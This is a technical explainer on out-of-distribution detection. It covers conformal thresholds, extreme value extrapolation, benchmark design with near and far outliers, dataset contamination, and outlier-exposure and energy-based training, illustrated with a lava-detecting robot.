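With 19 calibration inputs and continuous scores, the designer's actual false alarm rate exceeds 10% exactly when all 19 scores fall below the level that 90% of ordinary inputs stay under. The chance of this is 0.9^19, or about 13.5%, so roughly one designer in seven who follows the recipe perfectly gets more than twice the intended 5% rate. Half of all designers who follow it get a rate below 3.6%, which keeps the average at 5%.

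For other sample sizes, Bates and colleagues use an earlier result that the true rate follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ. For a 5% target, it gives:

| Calibration inputs | Threshold | Chance that the true rate exceeds 6% | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | Highest score | 31% | 13.5% |
| 99 | 5th highest | 28% | 2.5% |
| 999 | 50th highest | 8% | Almost 0% |
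| 9,999 | 500th highest | Less than 0.01% | Almost 0% |

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this on real images. They divided more than 530,000 pictures of house numbers into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold for a 10% false alarm rate, and measured the true rate on all the other pictures. The formula predicts that most of these rates will fall between 9.4% and 10.6%, and the 53 measured rates varied by about that much.

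The relative accuracy of the false-alarm rate depends on how many calibration inputs score above the threshold, so lower targets need more data to be equally accurate. With 1,600 inputs and a 1% target, only 16 score above the threshold, and the true false-alarm rate still has about a 3% chance of exceeding 1.5%.

Alice can ask for more than a low false alarm rate on average. Suppose she uses the highest calibration score as her threshold and wants to be 95% confident that her own false alarm rate is at most 5%. She then needs 0.95^n to be at most 5%, where n is the number of calibration inputs, so she needs at least 59 inputs. The same arithmetic applies to the 60 hazards without a miss, but ordinary inputs are easy to collect.

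Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that, with a chosen level of confidence, they are valid for every α at once. Alice could then pick α after looking at her scores. The adjustment makes the test somewhat less sensitive. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. Novello and colleagues applied a correction of this kind to the methods in OpenOOD, so that they could be 99% confident they had not understated the false alarm rates. The correction typically lowered the reported AUROC by one or two percentage points. That seems a small drop, though it is enough to change the ranking of methods that differ by a fraction of a point.

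### Extrapolating to very low false alarm rates

A robot that checks ten inputs a second with a 5% false alarm rate raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. Even a 0.1% rate can be too high. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which covers detecting attacks on industrial systems, uses that rate with one reading every ten seconds and gives an expected interval of about three hours between false alarms. To limit the robot to one false alarm a day, Alice would need a rate of 1 in 864,000, which requires at least 863,999 calibration inputs under the conformal rule.

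Extreme value methods try to reach such rates with less data by fitting a curve to the highest scores and extending it. In the usual version, peaks over threshold, the designer first picks a high starting level u, often the score that 98% of the calibration data stay below. The designer then takes the amounts by which the remaining scores exceed u and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to them. This has a scale σ and a shape γ. A negative γ means that scores have an upper limit, γ = 0 means that the tail falls off exponentially, and a positive γ means that it falls off more slowly. If p_u is the share of scores above u, the threshold for a false alarm rate α is

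τ = u + (σ/γ) × [(α/p_u)^(−γ) − 1],

or u + σ ln(p_u/α) when γ = 0.

The choice of curve comes from the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which shows that, for most common distributions, the excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution as u rises. The theorem doesn't determine how high u has to be. *A Framework for End-to-End Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Transportation Networks* (2019) follows the common advice to start at the 98% level and aim for a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

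Suppose Alice wants 1 in 100,000. Her 10,000 calibration inputs leave 200 scores above the 98% level, and she would expect only 0.1 of an input above the threshold she is looking for. Small errors in γ then have large effects. With σ = 1:

| True tail shape γ | Correct threshold, measured from u | True false alarm rate if Alice assumes γ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 5.3 | About 1 in 80 million |
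| 0 | 7.6 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 11.4 | About 7 in 100,000 |

With 200 excesses, the standard error of the estimated γ is about 0.07, so she could easily mistake one of these shapes for its neighbour.

Overestimating the tail is more dangerous than underestimating it, because a shortage of false alarms looks like good news. Alice's ordinary scores are normally distributed, so the theorem's limiting shape is γ = 0. If she assumes an exponential tail and matches σ to the average excess, her threshold comes out at 4.84 instead of the correct 4.26, because the 98% level is not far enough out for the limit to be accurate. False alarms are then about 16 times rarer than she asked for, and detection of the far lava falls from 40% to 20%. She could not detect this loss from her ordinary data. Even the correct threshold catches much less than the 5% threshold, which caught 99% of the same lava.

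A fitted curve can't account for kinds of ordinary input that are missing from the calibration set. If one ordinary input in 20,000 is a patch of snow with a very high score, a set of 10,000 has about a 61% chance of containing none. The fit may then look excellent, but snow alone will cause five times as many false alarms as she planned. The fitting can also fail, as it did for some methods in *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024).

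Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, tested the peaks-over-threshold method on seven public datasets, using only normal data to fit the detector and the tail. With a target of 1%, the measured false alarm rate was between 0.96% and 1.8% on six datasets and 4.1% on the seventh, which has 64 measurements per input. With a target of 0.1%, the rates ranged from 0.01% to 1.2%. Asadi attributes the overshoot to the difficulty of estimating densities in many dimensions. Setting the thresholds on training scores probably contributed. Neither target was low enough to test the method where it is most needed, at false alarm rates too low to estimate directly from the data.

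*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) also aims for 1%, which it describes as a target, not a guarantee. It fits a distribution to the top 2% of scores and requires at least 30 of them, so about 15 or more scores lie above the final threshold. At that rate, a conformal threshold would work with fewer assumptions.

### When new ordinary data differ from the calibration set

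The conformal guarantee requires the calibration scores and the new ordinary score to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same scores is equally probable. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this requirement, but readings from a moving robot mostly don't, because each one resembles the one before.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) gives several examples of how exchangeability fails. Hot days tend to follow hot days. A model calibrated on data from January to November makes predictions that are far too low once something goes viral. Share prices move through calm and volatile periods, so a threshold set in a calm period is too strict for a volatile one.

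A lasting change alters the long-run false alarm rate. If rain raises all of Alice's ordinary scores by 1, her false alarm rate goes from 5% to 26%, and she couldn't have predicted this from dry-weather readings, however many she had. When readings merely resemble their neighbours, the long-run rate may still be about right, but false alarms arrive in clusters and the calibration set is less informative than its size suggests. Ten thousand readings from one afternoon may contain only a few independent situations. Robotics researchers often avoid this by giving each whole run a single score.

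Methods that add up evidence over time are more fragile. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied a monitor that combines many conformal p-values and raises an alarm when the accumulated evidence passes a limit. If the scores are exchangeable, it should raise a false alarm in at most 3 of 60 runs on average. In a simulation, it raised false alarms in 2 or 3 runs when each 96-step forecast was scored on fresh data. When consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 steps, as they would with a new forecast at every step, it raised false alarms in 58 or 59 runs, even though nothing had changed. A single fixed threshold would not fail this badly, because it doesn't accumulate the repeated evidence.

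One remedy is to adjust the threshold as conditions change. *Sequential Score Adaptation with Extreme Value Theory for Robust Railway Track Inspection* (2015) does this because changing light and viewpoints make the false alarm rate of a fixed threshold vary widely. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) presents a method that learns how much weight to give each calibration score. A simpler scheme gives older scores less weight. Weighting reduces the effective amount of data. If the newest score has a weight of 1 and each earlier score counts 1% less than the one after it, the total weight can never exceed 100, so the p-value cannot fall below about 1%, however long the record.

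An adaptive threshold can also adapt to the hazard. Han and colleagues found that a forecasting model that kept updating itself absorbed a lasting change within one forecast period, after which its errors no longer revealed the change, while the errors of the original, frozen model stayed high. The spacecraft method slows this adaptation by limiting each threshold change to 5% per window, but a fault that grows slowly enough could still raise the threshold along with its own scores. Updating only on data that someone has checked would be safer, if there is time to check it.

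### The detection rate is whatever results

All of these guarantees concern false alarms. Suppose Alice's score is a random number that ignores the input. The conformal threshold still guarantees her a 5% false alarm rate, but it detects only 5% of the lava.

Real detectors do better than that, but by very different amounts. Asadi's results show what the same procedure caught on different datasets:

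| Dataset | AUROC | Detection rate, 1% target | Detection rate, 0.1% target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web traffic (KDD-http) | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Handwriting (Pendigits) | 0.97 | 19% | 1% |
| Email traffic (KDD-smtp) | 0.88 | 68% | 67% |
| Mammograms | 0.87 | 34% | 20% |

On Pendigits the false alarm rate was 1.1%, almost exactly as intended, but the detector missed four outliers in five. On email traffic it caught over three times as many, despite a much lower AUROC. Asadi could fill in this table only because the datasets include labelled outliers.

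Bates and colleagues found a similar spread with a different guarantee, which limits the average share of alarms that are false. They set the limit at 20% for each of seven datasets and used the same type of detector on all of them. It caught 98% of the outliers in the space shuttle data and almost none in a collection of object images.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) nevertheless say in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* that a conformal threshold guarantees their detection rate. Their detector uses five models to reconstruct each step a reinforcement learning agent takes, and treats large errors as a sign that the environment has changed. The calibration set contains only consecutive steps from the training environment. Even if those steps were exchangeable, they could only show how often ordinary steps raise an alarm.

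Taken literally, their algorithm would raise an alarm on 75% to 95% of ordinary steps when the promised detection rate is 95%, because it sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of ordinary errors and raises an alarm when all five models' errors reach it. It would also flag at least that share of steps in changed environments if errors there did not tend to be smaller than in the training environment, but that is an assumption about the changes. The paper reports AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 on four simulated tasks, but no detection rate at a chosen threshold to compare with the promised one.

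## Near and far outliers in test sets

Asadi's datasets came with labelled outliers. Image researchers usually train a classifier on one public dataset and treat another dataset, with different categories, as the outliers. This gives them as many outliers as they want, but the results depend heavily on which outlier dataset they pick. A detector for animal photographs should reject handwritten digits easily and have more trouble with an unfamiliar species. Benchmarks therefore divide outliers into near ones, which resemble the ordinary data, and far ones, which plainly don't.

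### Ways to measure nearness

Outliers can resemble the ordinary data because they come from the same source. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 categories, both drawn from the same larger collection, so their images have much the same style and differ only in subject. Resemblance can also mean closeness in meaning. The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) has a hard half and an easy half, based on how far apart categories are in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. People can also judge resemblance by eye. The survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) defines near outliers as samples that share visual similarities with the ordinary data, which leaves the decision to whoever looks at them.

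Winkens and colleagues (2020) proposed a number instead, the confusion log probability (CLP), based on how readily classifiers mistake the outliers for ordinary data. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) gives the formula. For one outlier x, take the probability that each of N classifiers assigns to an ordinary class k, and average over the classifiers. Then average over all the outliers in the test set D and take the logarithm:

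CLP_k = log [ (1/|D|) Σ_x (1/N) Σ_j p_j(k | x) ].

If classifiers give a set of dog pictures an average probability of 10% of being cats, the CLP for cats is −2.3. If the average is one in a thousand, it is −6.9. The 2022 paper sets the boundary between near and far at 6.5, ignoring the minus sign, or a probability of about 0.15%. Each ordinary class has its own CLP, so some pairs of datasets fall on both sides of the boundary, and the paper labels them both near and far. Calculating the CLP requires examples of the outliers, so Alice couldn't use it to find out how near her lava is.

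### OpenOOD's two groups

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues define near and far outliers differently depending on the dataset. When CIFAR-10 is the ordinary data, they group outliers by source and meaning. The near group is CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show objects, and the far group is handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. They removed about 2,500 images whose subjects overlapped with CIFAR's categories.

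ImageNet-1K, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 categories, is too varied to sort this way, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the outlier sets by how well existing detectors did on each. The hard sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, became the near group. NINCO is a collection of 5,879 images that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked by hand in *In or Out?*. The easier sets, iNaturalist (plants), Textures and OpenImage-O, became the far group. Because Zhang and colleagues chose ImageNet's near group for its difficulty, the fact that detectors do worse on it is not a discovery.

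The gap between near and far outliers is still large. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists recent results for ImageNet-1K, including those of the paper's own detector, InterNeg. InterNeg uses CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match images with captions, to compare each image with the names of the 1,000 ordinary categories and with 2,000 unrelated terms. The better the unrelated terms fit, the more unusual it rates the image. It also extends the list of unrelated terms during the test, using images it has already marked as outliers with high confidence. MCM, an older CLIP detector, uses only the ordinary names. ASH, SCALE and ReAct work with conventional image classifiers.

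| Detector | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAPT (CLIP, with extra training) | 82.6% | 94.3% | 59% | 25% |
| InterNeg (CLIP) | 82.2% | 96.7% | 65% | 17% |
| ASH | 82.2% | 96.1% | – | – |
| SCALE | 81.4% | 96.5% | – | – |
| ReAct | 79.9% | 93.7% | – | – |
| AdaNeg (CLIP) | 76.7% | 96.4% | 68% | 17% |
| NegLabel (CLIP) | 75.2% | 94.9% | 69% | 24% |
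| MCM (CLIP) | 60.1% | 84.8% | 79% | 69% |

If FPR95 has its usual meaning here, the best of these detectors missed more than half of the near outliers at a 5% false alarm rate.

Detectors rank differently on near and far outliers. Of the ten detectors that Xu and colleagues compare, LAPT comes first on the near group and sixth on the far group, while AdaNeg comes eighth on near and third on far. Zhang and colleagues found sharper reversals. The standard baseline, maximum softmax probability (MSP), uses the classifier's confidence in its top label. ViM, a more elaborate score, beats MSP on ImageNet's far group, with an AUROC of 92.7% against 85.2%, but loses on the near group, 72.1% to 76.0%. A team that chose between the two using only far outliers would end up with the worse detector for near ones.

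### Near for one model, far for another

Whether near or far outliers are harder to detect also depends on the detector. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, compared two detectors with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data. ODIN adjusts a trained classifier's confidence, while SNGP makes the network itself sensitive to an input's distance from the training data. At a 5% false alarm rate, ODIN missed 4% of Tiny ImageNet, which OpenOOD counts as near, and 51% of the house numbers, which it counts as far. SNGP missed 14% of Tiny ImageNet and 5% of the house numbers. ODIN's low miss rate on Tiny ImageNet may be partly due to how the images were prepared, since Zhang and colleagues excluded one resized version of that dataset whose artefacts made detection trivial. But that wouldn't explain ODIN's high miss rate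 on the house numbers.

The same comparison shows how resetting the threshold for each outlier set can make a test misleading. When the threshold is set so that false alarms and misses are equally common, both of ODIN's error rates are 4.7% on Tiny ImageNet and 18.5% on house numbers. No single threshold gives both results, because the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold depends only on the ordinary data and so is the same for both outlier sets. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that a system in use has only one threshold.

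In other tests, too, detectors did worse on a far group than on a near one, the reverse of what the labels suggest. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 80.3% for MSP on the near group and 77.8% on the far group. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report a similar result for sensor recordings and other time series. Mahalanobis distance, the kind of scaled distance that Alice might use, had an AUROC of 91.9% on their near group but 74.7% on audio, one of their far groups. Their own detector, however, did slightly better on audio than on the near group.

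People and models also differ in which objects they confuse. The detector with the best average on NINCO combined a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, with Mahalanobis distance. At a 5% false alarm rate, it missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often took for sea lions, an ImageNet category. It also missed 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. Many people would make the first mistake, but few would make the second. The fur seal pictures did contain enough information to identify most of the animals, since a version of the classifier with fur seals among its categories recognised 92% of them.

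The same model can make an outlier set look near or far, depending on how it is used to compare images. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) took four outlier sets that researchers traditionally treat as far from ImageNet and used CLIP's image features to measure each image's similarity to its nearest match among 25,000 ImageNet photographs. At the threshold that accepted 95% of new ImageNet photographs, between 93.7% and 99.3% of the outliers also passed, so this measure barely separated them from ImageNet photographs. InterNeg, which uses the same version of CLIP but compares images with words, accepts an average of only 14% of the images in these sets.

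The choice of ordinary data matters just as much. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven detectors on 17 ordinary datasets, and every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one. With outliers drawn from the same pool, Mahalanobis distance missed 96% of them when the ordinary data was ImageNet-1K and 2% when it was a set of bird photographs. When the researchers kept the data and swapped CLIP for another vision-language model, the best of five detectors changed in 7 of 13 settings. A team that retrains its model therefore can't assume that the outliers in its old near group are still the hardest to detect.

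Vision-language models raise a further difficulty because their training data is so broad. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, which probably include many of the things an ImageNet benchmark treats as unknown. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) observes that detection tests fix the boundary between known and unknown in advance and don't directly compare how different pretrained models recognise the same concepts.

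### Ordinary objects among the outliers

Some images in outlier sets aren't outliers by the benchmark's own rule. Bitterwolf and colleagues define an ImageNet outlier as an image that contains no object from the 1,000 ordinary categories, even in the background. They checked 400 random images from each of the common test sets and found ordinary objects in 59.5% of Places, 57.0% of Species, 41.6% of SSB-hard and 25.6% of Textures. The rates were much lower for iNaturalist plants (2.5%) and OpenImage-O (4.9%).

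Some of these errors involve whole categories. Places includes hayfields, for example, and hay is an ImageNet category. Others occur in individual photographs, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra in a set of striped textures. One of the worst effects is that a better model can get a worse score. In a photograph of a flying fox, a bat that ImageNet doesn't cover, a strong classifier recognised oranges in the background and accepted the image with high confidence, which counted as a miss. A weaker classifier guessed that the bat was a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that the detector rejected the image, which counted as a success.

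When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, the measured miss rates on Species fell by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and 33.2 for Mahalanobis distance. On Places, they fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. Cleaning therefore also changed the difference between the two detectors' miss rates.

Contamination could lower even a perfect detector's score. Suppose a detector separates true outliers perfectly and gives images with ordinary objects the same scores as other ordinary images. On SSB-hard, the 58.4% of images that are true outliers always score higher than an ordinary image, and the other 41.6% do so half the time. The AUROC is then 0.584 + 0.416/2, or 79%. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector would appear to miss about 40% of the set, but all of those images contain ordinary objects. NINCO has no such limit, so the ceiling for the near group as a whole is about 90%, not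 far above the 82.6% that LAPT reached. OpenOOD's version of SSB-hard has slightly fewer categories than the one Bitterwolf and colleagues describe, so its ceiling may differ a little. De la Jara and colleagues recommend OpenOOD v1.5 as free of the known problems of older test sets, but it includes both SSB-hard and Textures.

Some published scores are higher than this kind of ceiling:

| Outlier set | Images with an ordinary object | AUROC ceiling if the detector treats them as ordinary | InterNeg's AUROC |
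| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5% | 70% | 95.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87% | 96.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 99% | 99.8% |

To reach 95% on Places, InterNeg must rate images with ordinary objects as more unusual than ImageNet photographs over 90% of the time. Those ratings are errors under Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition, but the benchmark counts them as successes. A defender of the benchmark could reply that a landscape with a small boat in it really is unlike a typical ImageNet photograph of a boat. Both views are reasonable, but they imply different goals for the detector, and a single score can't measure success at both.

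### Do the scores answer the right question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that cleaner test sets won't solve the main problem. Most detectors reuse a classifier trained only on ordinary categories. Some measure how far an input's features, the classifier's internal description of it, lie from those of the training data. Others measure how unsure the classifier is about which ordinary label to choose. Both methods can miss an outlier if its features are close to those of the training data and the classifier labels it confidently.

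Li and colleagues' simplest example is a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It was right on 95% of test images, but Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 in detecting dogs as outliers, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely.

To see how much larger models could improve outlier detection, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ordinary from outlier features, using labelled examples of both, which a real detector would not have. Even with features from a version of DINOv2, a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the AUROC fell more than five percentage points short of perfect on a hard outlier set. They call this error irreducible. That is a little too strong, since a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear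 one can't, but the result does suggest that increasing model size alone improves detection slowly.

Irrelevant features can also obscure useful ones. Keeping only the combinations of features that best separated a given outlier set raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one outlier set made detection worse on others, so Alice would need examples of lava to know which ones to keep.

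A classifier can be uncertain about the label of an ordinary input and confident about the label of an outlier. A photograph that shows several ImageNet objects is ordinary, but the classifier may well be unsure which one to name. Scores based on uncertainty separated such photographs from outliers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A language model that classifies how two sentences are related was right 96.3% of the time on its own dataset. But the threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary inputs also accepted more than 95% of the inputs from one other dataset and more than 92% from a second.

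Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Li and colleagues also report that uncertainty scores do no better than chance on striped textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues kept finding zebras in that category. SNLI, the first of the two language datasets, uses the same task with different sentences, so letting those inputs through may do no harm.

The usual remedies didn't solve the problem. Combining the two types of score helped on only some datasets, and training on outliers, the subject of the next section, had drawbacks of its own. Measuring a model's uncertainty about its own parameters has a basic flaw, because that uncertainty disappears with enough ordinary data even though the outliers remain. In a small experiment with three categories, detection got worse as the training set grew.

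De la Jara and colleagues report more encouraging results on repairs. They found that MCM measures only how clearly one label stands out from the rest, not how well the image matches any label. They built a detector that raises an alarm if the original score or either of these two signals is unusual, and they set it up using only ordinary data. Across five test settings, this lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. The method improved 61 of 65 combinations of detector and ordinary dataset. A score that measures the wrong thing can therefore still be made more useful, although 30% is a high miss rate for anything dangerous.

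Li and colleagues prefer methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but these again require guessing what the outliers will be like. They acknowledge that a classifier with an extra "anything else" category works only if its examples of that category represent future outliers, which is often unrealistic. Guérin and colleagues recommend aiming to catch the classifier's errors. For that aim, uncertainty about the label may even be the better thing to measure, provided that it is accurate.

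### Why a near test set is not a worst case

A detector that copes with near outliers can still miss ones that are farther away. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on 17 kinds of simple artificial image, including the plain black images that a broken or covered camera might produce. A ConvNeXt classifier, pretrained on a larger image collection and combined with Mahalanobis distance, had a good average on NINCO. However, it failed to flag any of the black, white and grey images, while a vision transformer with the same distance score flagged them all. Each of three feature-based scores failed several of these tests on at least 21 of the 26 models.

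For a detector with a fixed threshold, the worst hazards are inputs whose scores fall among those of ordinary data. These inputs may look ordinary to a person, or they may be as obviously different as a black rectangle. A near test set is worth running because it finds some of them and is harder for most detectors than a test set of digits or textures, but it can't show that no worse outlier exists.

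Nearness also does not measure harm. When a robot mistakes a doughnut for a bagel, the doughnut is a near outlier in the benchmark's sense, but the mistake hurts nobody. A car whose camera has gone black faces a far outlier and may crash.

Average scores give harmless and dangerous outliers the same weight. If 1% of the outliers in a test set are hazards, a detector can catch 99% of the outliers and miss every hazard. This can happen even when the detector scores high on both near and far outliers. The hazards that appear in use may also differ from those in the test.

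Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the result for each class of outlier alongside any average, so that readers can look up the classes that matter to them. Alice could then check how a detector did on glowing metal or hot coals, if the test set included them.

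## Training on real stand-in outliers

A test set of outliers shows Alice only how her detector performs on those outliers. She could also use outliers for training. She has no lava readings, but she could collect readings from snow, sand, gravel and swamp and train the robot's classifier to give low-confidence predictions on all of them, in the hope that it will do the same on lava. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* proposed this method for neural networks in 2018, and researchers still compare new methods with it.

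### The loss

Outlier exposure needs labelled ordinary data and an auxiliary dataset of outliers. Training minimises a single number, the loss, with one term for each dataset:

loss = average of −ln p(correct class | x) over ordinary inputs x + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ_c ln p(c | x′) over auxiliary outliers x′.

The first term is the usual classification loss, which is low when the classifier gives the correct class a high probability. The second term is lowest when the classifier gives each of the K classes the same probability, 1/K. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. The original experiments used a λ of 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

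Suppose Alice's classifier has three classes: dirt, grass and target. It gives a grass cell a 90% probability of being grass and 5% for each of the other classes, so the first term is −ln 0.9 = 0.105. It gives a patch of snow a 90% probability of being the target and 5% for each of the other classes, so the second term is −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.05 + ln 0.05)/3 = 2.03. With λ = 0.5, the total loss is 0.105 + 1.016 = 1.12. If training changes the probabilities for snow to 40%, 30% and 30%, the second term falls to 1.11, close to its minimum of ln 3 = 1.10, and the total loss falls to 0.66.

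The novelty score here is 1 minus the highest class probability. Before training, the grass and the snow both score 0.1, so no threshold can separate them. After training, the snow scores 0.6.

A classifier that minimized this loss perfectly would be the best possible detector of the auxiliary outliers. Let r be the density of auxiliary outliers at an input divided by the density of ordinary data there. If the input has one clear label, the loss is lowest when the top probability is (1 + λr/K)/(1 + λr). With Alice's three classes and λ = 0.5, that is 100% where r = 0, 78% where r = 1 and 44% where r = 10. Confidence falls as r rises, so the classifier ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio, which is optimal by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. But the auxiliary outliers are snow and swamp, so this ranking is optimal only for detecting those. The loss does not constrain the classifier where neither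 dataset has examples, which may well include the lava.

Training also changes the scores of ordinary inputs, so Alice has to set a new threshold afterwards, using ordinary data that she kept out of training. The conformal guarantee on false alarms still holds. She still doesn't know her detection rate on lava, though she may have good reason to hope that it has gone up.

In the 2018 results, training on stand-in outliers lowered the average false alarm rate at the threshold that caught 95% of the test outliers. The rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5% with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, and from 62.7% to 38.5% with CIFAR-100. These are averages over several outlier sets, some of them plain noise, and setting the thresholds required the test outliers themselves.

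### What the auxiliary data need

Outlier exposure might carry over to unseen outliers because it changes what the network learns. The classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks could barely detect dogs because it had never had to tell them from cats. If the auxiliary data contain foxes, rabbits and sheep, the network has to learn more about what distinguishes cats from other animals, and some of that will probably help it detect dogs. But a network may learn only what separates cats from those particular animals. Which happens seems to depend mostly on the auxiliary data.

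The diversity of the outliers matters more than the number of images. In the original experiments, a CIFAR-10 classifier reached an average AUPR of 78.5% when exposed to 10 of the CIFAR-100 categories, 85.1% with 30, and 85.3% with 50. Adding more categories after that barely helped. Cutting the main auxiliary set, a huge collection of tiny web images, to 50,000 examples made almost no difference.

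The auxiliary data should also resemble the ordinary data in everything except what makes them outliers. In the text experiments, detection improved when the researchers gave the auxiliary text the same structure as the ordinary text, because the network could no longer tell the two apart by superficial cues. Alice could easily make the same mistake by recording snow and swamp with a different sensor that reads slightly high. The network may then learn to detect that sensor's offset and miss the lava, which the robot's own sensor will record without the offset.

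Stand-ins that resemble the future hazards would help even more, but Alice can't choose them without knowing what those hazards are. Li and colleagues give a small example of how much resemblance can matter. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, plus a third class of outliers made up of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines than with cups.

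For a fair test, the auxiliary data must not overlap in content with the test outliers, even if the files have different names. The code release *outlier exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2019) includes an auxiliary set of 300,000 images, cleaned of anything belonging to the categories of CIFAR or of Places and LSUN, two scene datasets that researchers commonly use as test outliers. Pretraining can still expose a model to the content of the test outliers. Li and colleagues compared 54 image models on an outlier set drawn from ImageNet-21K, a larger relative of ImageNet-1K. Among the most accurate models, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K had a much higher AUROC than the others, though their accuracy on ordinary images was nearly the same.

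Alice's robot would be safer in use if her auxiliary data included lava. But if a benchmark's test outliers overlap with the auxiliary data, the benchmark measures how well the detector recognises outliers it was shown in training, when Alice wants to know how well it detects unfamiliar ones.

### Energy in place of confidence

A classifier computes a raw number, or logit, for each class before it turns them into probabilities. Logits of 5, 2 and 2 give the top class a probability of 91%, and so do logits of 10, 7 and 7, because only the differences count. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a score that keeps the overall size. The energy of an input with logits f_c is

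E(x) = −ln Σ_c exp(f_c(x)),

which is −5.1 in the first case and −10.1 in the second. Higher energy counts as more unusual. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 classifier was 100% confident about an ordinary photograph and 99% confident about a house number, but the energies were −11.2 and −7.1.

The energy score works on any trained classifier. Liu and colleagues also fine-tune the classifier with auxiliary outliers, replacing the second term of outlier exposure with two penalties:

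average of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² over ordinary inputs + average of max(0, m_out − E(x′))² over auxiliary outliers.

With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, an ordinary input at −20 has a penalty of 9, and so does an outlier at −8. An outlier at −3 has none. Training therefore opens a gap between the two groups and stops pushing once an input is on the right side of its margin. (The paper lists candidate margins the other way round, which would leave no gap and is presumably a misprint.)

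Liu and colleagues averaged the miss rates over six outlier sets, each at a 5% false alarm rate:

| Detector | Trained on outliers? | Misses, CIFAR-10 | Misses, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | No | 51.0% | 80.4% |
| Energy score | No | 33.0% | 73.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 8.5% | 58.1% |
| Energy fine-tuning | Yes | 3.3% | 47.6% |

Training on outliers made a very large difference on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure missed more of the test outliers than Mahalanobis distance, which used no outliers in training, and the best detector still missed almost half. The auxiliary data were web images from which Liu and colleagues had removed only the examples found in CIFAR. Four of the six test sets were photographs of scenes, so the network may have seen similar scenes in training. Liu and colleagues also chose the margins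 on a validation set, so the method relies on stand-ins for tuning as well as training.

### Learning from an unlabelled log

To use either loss, Alice needs to know which inputs are outliers. A log from a robot in use mixes outliers with ordinary inputs, and if she treated the whole log as auxiliary outliers, she would train the classifier to be unsure about ordinary inputs such as grass. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022) presents WOODS, a method that trains on such a mixture. It maximizes the share of the log classified as outliers while keeping the false alarm rate on known ordinary data below a chosen level α and the ordinary classification loss below another chosen level.

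This is the principle Blanchard and colleagues used for unlabelled logs, in a form that suits neural networks. Suppose a log of 10,000 inputs contains 1,000 outliers, and α is 5%. The detector can flag about 450 of the 9,000 ordinary inputs, and after that it can flag more of the log only by flagging outliers. If the log contains just 10 outliers, flagging all of them adds 10 alarms to about 500. The number of false alarms varies by chance by about 22 in either direction, so that variation would hide such rare hazards.

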